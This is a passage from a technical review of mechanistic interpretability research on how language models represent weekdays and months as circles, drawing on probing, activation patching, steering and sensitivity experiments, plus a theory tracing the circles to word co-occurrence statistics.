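Later work disputes that these are two different solutions. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each type. In both, the inputs to a group of first-layer neurons formed a filled disc, the shape produced by adding pairs of points on a circle, and this disc accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that all such networks use a single procedure. It approximates the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Researchers in this debate agree that the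 inputs lie on circles but disagree about what the network does next, so a circle is weak evidence of how a network calculates, and weaker still in a language model trained on ordinary text.

### Writing a new day into the plane

Engels and colleagues tested the calendar circles with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Combining seven starting days with seven durations gave 49 weekday prompts, and the months gave 144. They counted an answer as correct if the model scored the right day or month higher than the others.

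| Model | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has circles for both days and months, but it did about as well as guessing on the arithmetic. A model can therefore arrange days in a circle without being able to add with them. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B failed at the same arithmetic in plain numbers, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

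Of Mistral's 19 wrong months, 17 were one month too early, as if the model had rotated slightly too little around the circle or miscounted by one. By contrast, 18 of Llama's 20 weekday errors were "Tuesday" or "Thursday", whatever the question.

To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the token for the starting day, one layer at a time. They first reduced the activations at that token to their five leading principal components, so that a probe would have less room to fit accidents of a small dataset. Then they fitted a "circular probe", a linear map P from these five numbers to a point on a circle. It minimises the sum over all prompts of

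‖P · W · x − (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))‖²

where x is the activation, W picks out the five components, and a is the number of the starting day. For the months, 12 replaces 7.

To turn Monday into Friday, they took the average activation over all prompts, x̄, and moved it within the probe's plane until the probe gave the point for Friday:

x_new = x̄ + Wᵀ · P⁺ · (circle(Friday) − P · W · x̄)

Here P⁺ converts the two circle coordinates back into the five components. The target point comes from the formula for a circle, so the method uses no activation from a prompt about Friday. Because the average is the same for every prompt, the new activation holds nothing specific to Monday. If "Two days from Monday is" now leads to "Sunday", the later layers must have got "Friday" from the plane. Engels and colleagues replaced the rest of the activation with the average because a model may hold backup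 copies of the same information elsewhere that could counteract the change.

Engels and colleagues ran 294 such interventions for the weekdays and 1,584 for the months. They measured the effect by subtracting the new answer's logit from the original answer's, where a logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token. In the early layers, writing a new point into the plane had almost the same effect as patching the whole layer from a run with the other day or month, particularly for the weekdays. It usually worked better than patching all five principal components and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. This suggests that the rest carries some information about the original day or month, as they had feared.

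Intervening on the plane they had found earlier by clustering the elements of a sparse autoencoder also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average logit difference after the intervention was −2.58 with the circular probe and −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane (lower is better). When they applied the two layer-8 probes at layer 6, the circular probe had almost no effect, with a difference of 0.03, while the autoencoder's plane reached −2.32. The autoencoder search used no labels and no arithmetic prompts, yet it found a plane that the model also uses in this task, and that plane transferred better to layer 6 than the one fitted to the task.

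In a last variation, Engels and colleagues set Mistral's position in the plane at layer 5 to points that no real day occupies. They varied the radius from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and the angle in 100 steps, and recorded which day the model ranked highest at each point. They concluded from the resulting map that the angle encodes the starting day.

### What these interventions leave open

The overwriting experiments are good evidence that the plane encodes the starting day and that later layers read it from there. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe would provide. But the experiments don't show that the model reaches its answer by moving along the circle.

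A model could pass these tests without any rotation. Suppose that its later layers have one fixed direction for each day and select the day whose direction best matches the point in the plane. They then look up the answer in a table with 49 entries. Writing Friday's point into the plane would make this model answer as if the prompt had said Friday. It would also pass the sweep over radius and angle, because seven evenly spaced directions divide the plane into seven wedges that meet at the centre, and within a wedge the radius makes no difference. A model that converts Friday into the number 5, adds 2 and converts 7 into Sunday would pass as well. (Whether points between two days mean anything to the model is a separate question, which steering between days addresses.)

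Telling these procedures apart requires looking at where the model combines the day with the duration. Engels and colleagues traced this to the final token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the answer. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, copies the starting day to that token at around layers 15 to 17, and the interventions on the day token lose their effect at about the same depth. The MLPs, the blocks of neurons that process each token separately, combine the day with the duration.

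At the final token, the leading principal components showed no obvious circle of answers. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that predicts the activations with separate terms for the starting day and the duration, and subtracted the prediction. The residuals at layer 25 of Mistral formed a very clear circle in the order of the answers. They suggested that the late MLPs may use something like the clock or pizza algorithm. The circle is weak support for this, because a model that found the answer by counting or from a table could also place the answers on a circle if it represents "Sunday" the same way whenever it is about to write the word.

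Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, confirmed the different roles of the two positions in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used the same month prompts, plus weekday and clock tasks. To change January into February, for example, they added the difference between the average activations for the two months. Doing this at the starting month's token shifted the answer in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and a similar change at the duration token worked over the same range. At the final token, adding the difference between two predicted months worked in roughly the last third. These differences can be computed whether or not the months are arranged in a circle, so the results support the timing that Engels and colleagues found but don't show how the models add.

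### Six plus August equals fourteen

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined the combining step in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours of the day, and plain sums of two numbers up to 100. For the August question, they found that the model first treats August as 8 and computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February.

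The model's errors are the first hint that it may not calculate by rotating around the month circle. With January as 1, it answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% when the sum was larger and the answer wrapped past December. Rotation should be no harder when the answer wraps. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because only the second group includes durations of 13 to 24 months. For durations of up to 12 months, overall accuracy was 82%. Sixty-six of those 144 questions don't wrap, and the model got all of them right, so it must have answered about two thirds of the other 78 correctly. The wording of the prompt also matters. Haim and McNamee measured 95% accuracy for the same model on the month prompts of Engels and colleagues, comparing only the scores of the twelve months. At that accuracy, the model can have missed at most about a tenth of the questions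 that wrap. The errors alone would therefore be weak evidence against rotation.

**Locating the variables.** Feucht and colleagues next used distributed alignment search, a method that looks for the part of an activation that holds a given variable. The researcher names a variable, such as the starting month, and states what the output should be if that variable changed. The search then learns a small subspace that produces this output when its contents are swapped between prompts, while the model itself stays fixed. If R holds the subspace's perpendicular unit directions, h the original activation and h′ the activation from another prompt, the swap is

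h_new = h + R · (Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

For example, putting the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December, two months after October. The subspaces had up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and sums. Feucht and colleagues tested them on pairs of prompts that they had not used in the search.

At the final token, just before the MLP of layer 18, such swaps gave the expected answer 93% of the time for the starting month and 98% for the duration. For weekdays, both figures were about 99%. Just after the MLP, the success rate for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer began to work instead (85% for months and 98% for weekdays). The MLP of layer 18 thus seems to combine the month and the duration. Plain sums showed a similar pattern, although the search could separate the two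 summands in only about 62–64% of cases.

If the model adds numbers in both tasks, patching the result of a sum into a month question should work, and so should the reverse. Feucht and colleagues patched the answer subspace from "6+8=" into month prompts, and the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it answers ordinary month questions. The same patch worked at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours. In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model output 14. Patches in this direction produced the predicted number more than 60% of the time, counting cases where the model added an extra hundred (114, for example), and never produced a month.

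The second direction is the strongest evidence in the paper. The sums 3 and 15 both correspond to March, so they are the same point, at 90°, on a circle of twelve months. Patching from prompts with these sums led to different numbers, which could not happen if layer 18 held only the position on that circle. The model often had the right sum even when it named the wrong month. Patching from a question it answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", produced the correct sum, 30, in 63% of interventions. So the failure lies in converting the sum to a month, which would also explain why answers that wrap are harder.

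**Circles with other periods.** The sums at layer 18 involve circles other than the calendar circles. A Fourier feature with period T represents a number n as the point (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)) on a circle, so numbers that differ by T share the same point. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes for such features on plain sums and recovered the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit a decimal system. The same probes also showed circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 when applied to the calendar questions. The table gives the angles of three sums on some of these circles and, for comparison, on a month circle.

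| Sum | Period 12 (months) | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60° | 0° | 144° | 72° | 36° |
| 4 | 120° | 0° | 288° | 144° | 72° |
| 14 | 60° | 0° | 288° | 144° | 252° |

The month circle cannot separate 2 from 14. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 cannot separate 4 from 14, because these share a last digit, but a longer period can. (Other studies have found such features combined with a straight direction into a helix.)

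To check that the model uses these features, Feucht and colleagues steered with them. For "four months after March" the sum is 7, and setting the angles to those of 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over all prompts, the steering moved probability to the intended answers. It was less reliable on single prompts, working for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failing with "three months after January". It also required a radius ten times the natural one, and they acknowledge that these features may not fully override the later computation. This might be partly because they left the rest of the activation in place, whereas Engels and colleagues had averaged it out. Steering an activation that far outside its usual range gives weaker evidence than patching between real prompts.

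To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues selected 28 of the neurons in layer 18's MLP (about 0.2%) whose output falls largely within the answer subspace for plain sums. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy from 95% to 24% on sums, from 81% to 37% on months and from 92% to 41% on weekdays (for durations within one cycle). When they kept these 28 and set every other neuron in that MLP to zero, accuracy was still 86% on sums, 78% on months and 90% on weekdays. The neurons divide into groups by period. A period-5 neuron has an activation pattern that repeats each time the sum increases by five, and it writes to the plane of the period-5 feature, where the group's outputs add up to a vector at the correct angle.

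Each neuron in this MLP multiplies two values that it reads from the activation. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depends mainly on the starting month, day or hour, and the other depends mainly on the duration. The formulas for adding angles contain products of this kind, with one factor from each input. Llama-3.1-8B may therefore do something similar to Nanda's network, but with periods that come from decimal numbers.

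Feucht and colleagues repeated the circular probe of Engels and colleagues in Llama-3.1-8B. They found the circle across the layers at the token for the starting month or day. At the final token, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, although the answer could already be patched after layer 18. This result is not conclusive by itself, because the probe could have missed a faint circle at layer 18. It covers only the five leading principal components, and in Mistral the circle of answers became clear only after Engels and colleagues had subtracted the influence of the inputs. Anyone proposing a faint circle would still need to explain why 3 and 15 remain distinct at that layer.

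The weekday results fit this account less well. When Feucht and colleagues patched between weekdays and sums, the numbers were consistently off by four, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They have no good explanation for either numbering. Removing the 28 neurons damaged the model's performance on weekday questions, which shows that it relies on them, but we don't know which number it assigns to which day.

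### How far the two accounts fit together

Most of the results are compatible because they concern different stages. Engels and colleagues intervened on the starting day or month in early layers, while Feucht and colleagues located the addition at the final token in layer 18. Both results could hold in a model that stores August on the month circle, passes the number 8 to the final token, adds 6 in the MLP of layer 18 to get 14, and in later layers converts 14 to February and places it on a circle again. Overwriting August with another month would change this model's answer too, because it would change the number that goes into the sum.

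The two papers conflict over whether models find the answer by a clock or pizza procedure on the calendar circle. Engels and colleagues suggested this only as a possibility, and the patching results for Llama-3.1-8B are strong evidence against it. The question is still open for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the models Engels and colleagues studied. Haim and McNamee found the same two phases in Mistral as in Llama 3.1, but any method that does the addition at the final token would produce them. Feucht and colleagues warn that their mechanism may not carry over to other models. They also tested only addition, so a question like "What month is four months before July?" might involve a different process.

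The combined sequence is missing the step from the month circle to the number. No linear function can turn the month circle into the period-10 circle. A linear function sends the midpoint of two points to the midpoint of their images, and all pairs of opposite months share a midpoint, the centre, so their images would have to share one too. But on the period-10 circle, January and July (1 and 7) are at 36° and 252°, while February and August (2 and 8) are at 72° and 288°, and these pairs have different midpoints. Either a nonlinear step converts the circle into a number, perhaps in the MLPs at the month token, which Engels and colleagues found to matter for the task, or the number comes from some part of the activation outside the circle's plane. One could test this by overwriting the month circle in Llama-3.1-8B and checking whether the period-10 angle at layer 18 changes to match the new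 month. Neither paper reports that experiment.

If the plane supplies the number, the calendar circle works as a stored label for the month, and the arithmetic happens elsewhere. Multidimensional features would still be relevant to calculation, because the period-5 and period-10 features at layer 18 also need two coordinates each, and groups of neurons jointly set their angles. The period-2 feature needs only a single direction for even or odd, since for whole numbers its sine is always zero and its cosine is 1 or −1. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons that write to it, the model's probability shifted from the right answer to its neighbours.

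## Whether the weekday circle is a continuous ring or seven separate points

The seven days of the week take up only seven points on the circle. If the points in between, such as those between Tuesday and Wednesday, also represent something in the model, the circle is a continuous representation of time. Otherwise, the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle, and the arcs connecting them were added by researchers.

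Olah raised the question in Anthropic's July 2024 update. He thought it plausible that a set of one-dimensional features could describe any multidimensional feature, so the choice between the two descriptions must depend on which is more natural. He suggested continuity as a test. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a single multidimensional feature. Engels and colleagues do not require continuity in their definition of an irreducible feature, but they point out that it would lower the mixture index and make the circle look more like a genuine representation of time.

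Fitting a smooth curve through seven points does not show that the representation is continuous, because the fitting procedure supplies everything between the points. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) also ask for evidence that some inputs naturally produce activations between those for the days, and that these activations affect the output as an intermediate value would.

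### Very early and very late on Monday

In the plots by Engels and colleagues, the days formed clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring corners. To test whether points could fall between the corners, the researchers gave Mistral 7B the phrases "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and the same for the other six days. They projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane in which the plain weekday names vary most. "Very early" moved a day towards the previous one and "very late" moved it towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. The researchers concluded that the model's circles reflect a continuous notion of time.

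The shifts are in the directions expected from a continuous ring. But the evidence is a plot of 14 phrases at a layer close to the output, with no phrases unrelated to time, so "very rainy on Monday" might move the point just as far. Engels and colleagues also did not test whether the shifts affect what the model does. Their sweep over radius and angle cannot settle this, because the top-ranked day alone does not show whether the model treats a point between two days as midnight or as the nearer day.

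### Steering along a fitted curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", grouped the questions by their correct answer, and averaged the layer-28 activations in each group. They then fitted a smooth closed curve, a cubic spline, through the seven averages.

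They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The distance between two such lists p and q is the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = √( ½ · Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The distance between two lists of probabilities is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. If the model always gave all the probability to one day, every pair of days would be at distance 1 and the outputs would not form a circle. In practice, the model gives most of the remaining probability to neighbouring days. Suppose it gives the right day 90% and each neighbour 5%. The output for Monday is then at distance 0.76 from the output for Tuesday, 0.97 from Wednesday and 1 from Thursday. Neighbouring days are closer together, so the outputs form a loop in calendar order.

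Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of days along both curves. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. When they used straight-line distances between the activations instead, the correlations fell to 0.89 and 0.53. They concluded that the two curves have approximately the same shape.

The correlation for weekdays is weaker evidence than it seems. Distance along an evenly spaced loop is proportional to the number of days between two points, so any two such loops in calendar order have a correlation of 1. The comparison also uses only the seven averages, so it doesn't test the points between them.

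The steering experiments do involve those points. To get from Tuesday to Friday, for example, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with 50 successive points, either along the curve or along a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve, the probability moved steadily from Tuesday to Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle of the path an unrelated token sometimes became more likely than any day. The geometry of a circle helps explain the jumps. On a circle with radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where no day has a clear advantage.

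They also measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve during steering. For weekdays, this score was 0.34 when they steered along the activation curve and 0.93 when they steered along straight lines. For months, the scores were 0.36 and 1.09. In a reverse experiment, they picked a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The activation paths they found resembled the activation curve more than a straight line (R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays).

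These results are good evidence that the arrangement of the days affects the output and that the curve is a better steering path than the straight line, but weaker evidence that the points between days have their own meaning. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so at layer 28 each day's logit depends fairly directly on the activation. Suppose steering from Monday to Tuesday raises Tuesday's logit at a steady rate, from 4 below Monday's to 4 above it. Tuesday's share of their combined probability then rises smoothly from 2% to 98%, and the two are equal halfway. The same would happen with any two answers whose logits change steadily. An even split between Monday and Tuesday is also different from a representation of midnight. Goodfire's *manifold steering*, an online account of this work, itself describes the outputs as seven clusters in a rough circle, with a path fitted through them.

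### Sensitivity between the days

Gupta and colleagues began with an earlier finding about how language models respond to small changes in their activations. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word. After the first layer, they replaced the activation A of one prompt with a blend A + α(B − A), where B is the activation of the other prompt and α rises from 0 to 1. When the last words were "very" and "in", the output barely changed at first, jumped, and then barely changed again. They call the parts where the output barely changes stable regions. When the last words were "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate, which they took to mean that both activations lie in the same region.

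Others call the flat parts activation plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, traced them to the MLPs in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus were flatter and the boundaries steeper when there were more layers between the change and the measurement.

If the weekdays are seven separate states, each should sit on a plateau of its own. Gupta and colleagues tested this with the Jacobian, a table of numbers ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ. Here x is the activation at the weekday token in layer 2, y is the resulting activation at the end of the sentence in layer 28, and each number gives the change in one entry of y per unit change in one entry of x. Their measure of sensitivity is the size of the whole table, known as the Frobenius norm:

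‖J‖ = √( Σ (∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ)² )

A low value means that small changes to x have little effect, whatever their direction.

They used 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", with all seven days. Arithmetic questions might have forced a discrete result, because the model then expects to name a day. Weekday names had 74% of the next-token probability after the questions of Wurgaft and colleagues, but only 2% after these sentences. Gupta and colleagues fitted a spline through the seven average activations, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, and moved an activation along it with

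x_new = x + σ(u) − c

where c is the average for the day in the sentence and σ(u) is the point at position u on the curve. They also tried points inside and outside the ring, from its centre to 1.6 times its radius.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday, and these minima extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how many times more sensitive the models were between the days than at them.

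| Model | Overall (Frobenius norm) | Moving around the ring | Moving towards or away from the centre | Moving in a random direction off the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.12 | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The effect is large for movement around the ring but small in other directions, and in GPT-2 XL it is weak even around the ring. The spokes are clear on a map of Llama's sensitivity, but they correspond to an overall difference of only 12%.

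Gupta and colleagues also steered around the ring in equal steps. When they steered at layer 2, the output followed a staircase pattern, hardly moving near each day and moving quickly between days. When they steered at layer 28, the response was smoother. This largely resolves the apparent conflict with Wurgaft and colleagues, who steered only at the late layer. On their arithmetic questions, too, moving the starting day at layer 2 produced a staircase, and moving the answer at layer 28 produced a smooth transition, though that comparison changes the token position as well as the layer. After an early change, the staircase also became more pronounced from layer to layer, which suggests that the later layers push an in-between activation towards one day or the other.

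Gupta and colleagues tested whether the output changes in seven steps simply because the model has seven weekday names to choose from. They removed those names from the output before measuring the change. The pattern weakened, but the seven peaks remained, and the individual tokens that showed the pattern most strongly were unrelated to weekdays.

### Where the model keeps the time of day

On an evenly spaced continuous ring, one hour spans about 2.1°, so if noon is the midpoint of a day, 11 p.m. should be 23.6° past it. Gupta and colleagues looked for such shifts using prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 clock times. Like Engels and colleagues, they found that early times moved a day towards the previous one and late times moved it towards the next. But the largest shift was only 6.3°, or about three hours on the ring, while the gaps between neighbouring days ranged from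 44.3° to 59.8°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday plane. The direction in which the activations varied most followed the clock time and was at an angle of 88° to the plane, and 99.8% of the variation among the average activations for different hours lay outside the plane.

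The remaining shift within the plane could still matter if later layers use it. Gupta and colleagues tested this with prompts that stop just before a time, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They calculated the model's average predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time. Moving the weekday activation halfway to the next or previous day changed this average by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size in a direction off the ring, taken from the difference between "late" and "early" phrases, made the predicted time 1.1 hours later, or 1.8 hours earlier when reversed. The test could therefore detect a change in the time of day.

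This test is much more demanding than a plot of shifted points, and its result is strong evidence against interpreting the arcs as hours. It does not exactly repeat the original experiment, though, because Engels and colleagues observed their shifts in Mistral 7B, whereas Gupta and colleagues ran these tests in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Uncertainty between two days

A point between two days could instead represent uncertainty about which of them is correct. That would fit the smooth transfer of probability that Wurgaft and colleagues observed. To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". The wording had five levels, from "always" one day and "never" the other, through an even split, to the reverse. They read the layer 28 activation at the final full stop.

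When a sentence was undecided between two weekdays, most activations stayed near the spoke of one of the two days and moved inwards as the sentence became less certain. If the ring were continuous, a sentence undecided between Monday and Wednesday would put the activation on the arc between them, near Tuesday. A plain average of the two days would also point towards Tuesday, but at 0.62 of the full radius, so in this plane it would look like a weak "Tuesday". When the two days were equally likely, the average radius was 21–27% smaller than for the most certain sentences. For days two apart, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. Five other sets of wordings, including stated odds and percentages, gave the same pattern.

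Measured from the centre of the ring, a spoke behaves much like a one-dimensional feature. Its direction identifies the day, and the distance along it reflects how strongly the sentence indicates that day, roughly as Olah's scaling condition requires. Neighbouring days matter most for a question about midnight, but the evidence for them is weakest because their spokes are too close together for the two groups of activations to separate cleanly.

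### Weekdays in ordinary web text

Time of day and uncertainty are only two guesses about what could lie between the days. To look for anything else, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane and analysed the rest.

In ordinary text, activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart, so the activations appear to fill the gaps between days. To find out where the scatter came from, Gupta and colleagues replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, which gave seven activations with the same preceding text. They found that the context mostly moves all seven days together, without changing their arrangement or turning the ring. For instance,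 if a context adds (0.5, 0.2) to every point, Monday moves from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.2).

Subtracting the average of the seven activations removes this shared movement. After the subtraction, the activations formed seven distinct clusters with a scatter of 0.23. The subtraction would not have hidden a continuous movement around the ring, because a rotation moves the seven days in different directions, and on an evenly spaced ring these movements cancel in the average.

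Because the original points are scattered, one excerpt's "Monday" can land on the arc between Monday and Tuesday in this plane, so a point on the arc may be within the model's normal range of activations. Later layers presumably use information from outside the plane to identify the day.

### Whether low sensitivity identifies real states

The argument from sensitivity assumes that the activations a model produces lie in regions of low sensitivity, and that points outside those regions are artificial. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this link is uncertain, though some earlier work supports it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from sparse autoencoder latents lack the plateaus of low sensitivity that surround real ones. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes real activations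 as robust to small changes, but more so in some directions than others.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) found that a related measure of the model's response was low at both natural and synthetic activations, but only the natural ones were surrounded by a barrier where the model drives nearby points apart. If the same holds for weekdays, the seven minima mean little by themselves, and the higher sensitivity between them matters more. Gupta and colleagues did find ridges of higher sensitivity between the weekdays, but these are pronounced only for movement around the ring.

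The choice of curve also matters, because a spline is only one of many possible routes from Monday to Tuesday, and another might avoid the ridge. Gupta and colleagues reply that anyone who steers along a fitted curve faces the same problem. That is a good reason not to read meaning into such curves, but a continuous path that nobody has fitted could still exist. The objection about the choice of curve applies less to the results on clock times and web text, because they start from activations that the model produced by itself.

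On balance, the evidence favours seven discrete states in Llama-3.1-8B. The evidence is weaker for Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, for which Gupta and colleagues report only the sensitivity measurements. By Olah's criterion, discrete states make it more natural to describe the weekdays as a set of one-dimensional features, one for each spoke. The circle is still real, because there would be no reason for seven unrelated features to line up in calendar order, and Gupta and colleagues don't claim otherwise. There seems to be no published reply to their paper as of early December 2026, although Engels and Michaud commented on a draft, as did Thomas Fel, a co-author of the manifold steering paper.

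### Colour as a fairer test

English has seven weekday names, and people seldom write about anything halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, so a model trained to predict text may gain little from representing points between the days. Gupta and colleagues therefore warn that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete, and suggest testing colour next.

Hue would be a good test case because it is circular and has real intermediate values. A prompt can specify a shade between red and yellow by name or by a numerical colour code. Researchers could fit a curve through half of the shades and check whether the other half fall on it. They could then steer the model to a point not used in the fit and see whether it describes the right shade. If sensitivity had minima only at common colour names, that would suggest language models form discrete states even for continuous concepts.

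The closest existing results cover parts of this test. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) showed vision-language models 11 images that changed gradually from yellow through orange to red. The representations moved along a straight line between the two end colours, as continuity would predict. But the images themselves changed gradually, and the positions alone do not show how later layers treat the shades in between. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) steered language models along curves for concepts that vary smoothly, but they interpolated between averages, so the same question arises about the points in between.

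Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a continuous quantity, the position of a car in a valley. They trained a small network to predict video frames of the car and fitted a curve to the network's activations according to the car's position. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous cars and then a jump to the end position. In that network, the points along the curve correspond to places where the car can be. The result doesn't carry over directly to language models, which learn about most continuous quantities through separate words and numbers.

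## Why calendar words end up arranged in circles

Months form a circle in models that differ in size, design and training, so the cause is probably something these models share. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) traces the circle to the text that models learn from. Writers mention neighbouring months together more often than distant ones. A model that compresses this pattern into a few dimensions will put the months on a circle, even if it never has to calculate with them.

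### From word counts to sines and cosines

The account starts with word embeddings, because methods such as word2vec learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the probability of finding words i and j in the same short stretch of text. Karkada and colleagues measure the association between the two words by

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / (½ · (P_ij + P_i·P_j))

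This number is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they appear together three times as often. Some of the same researchers had shown earlier that word2vec learns vectors whose dot products approximately reproduce the table of these numbers.

The main assumption is translation symmetry, which means that the association between two months depends only on the gap between them. January and February are then as closely associated as November and December, and each row of the twelve-by-twelve table is a copy of the row above, shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a table circulant. All circulant tables of the same size have the same eigenvectors, namely sines and cosines. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the table only rescales when it multiplies them, and the scaling factor is the eigenvalue.)

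Suppose each month has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each of its two neighbours and 0 with all other months. Number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December, and take a wave that completes k cycles per year, v_j = cos(2πkj/12). Multiplying the wave by the table gives, for month j, the month's own value plus half the value of each neighbour:

v_j + ½·v_(j−1) + ½·v_(j+1) = (1 + cos(2πk/12)) · v_j

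The wave keeps its shape, so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 + cos(2πk/12). The sine wave with the same k is also an eigenvector with this eigenvalue.

| Cycles per year (k) | Eigenvalue | Number of waves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.87 | 2 (cosine and sine) |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |

A month's coordinate along each component is its entry in the eigenvector, scaled to length 1, times the square root of the eigenvalue. The constant wave (k = 0) gives every month the same coordinate, so it disappears when PCA subtracts the average. The leading components are then the cosine and sine with one cycle per year, which place month j at

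0.56 · (cos(2πj/12), sin(2πj/12))

The twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order, with January at (0.56, 0), April at (0, 0.56) and July at (−0.56, 0). Counting December and January as neighbours is the only part of the calculation that builds in a circle.

The next pair of waves completes two cycles per year. This explains why the months rise and fall along a third principal component, bending the circle into a saddle shape like a Pringles crisp. In this example, the circle accounts for 37% of the variation among the months and the second pair for 30%. In real text, the association between months fades gradually as they get further apart instead of stopping after one month, so the slowest waves account for a larger share of the variation.

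### How closely real models match

Karkada and colleagues measured these associations in 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. The table for the months was close to circulant, and the association fell roughly exponentially as the gap between months grew. The predicted circle closely resembled both the word embeddings and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, for prompts such as "The month of the year is January". They also treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, and the embeddings of all 365 dates traced the predicted curves, so the arcs between the months contain real words, at least in word embeddings.

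"May" is off the circle in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the principal components. Gemma 2 2B also puts "May" off the circle when the prompt is the bare word, but with the longer prompt this distortion fades from layer to layer. The theory usually predicts the relative strengths of the waves correctly but not their absolute size, because the real table has negative eigenvalues, which the simple version of the theory rules out.

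*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the analysis on a smaller, 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The average association at each gap explained 87% of the variation in the table. In the first four principal components, the predicted positions of the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the actual ones, compared with 0.35 with shuffled month labels.

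These figures strongly support the theory of word embeddings. Extending it to language models is less secure because the proofs do not cover transformers, whose activations depend on context. Karkada and colleagues justify the extension by citing the similar plots and other studies in which language models learn word-pair statistics before more complex patterns.

### Why the circle survives without month pairs

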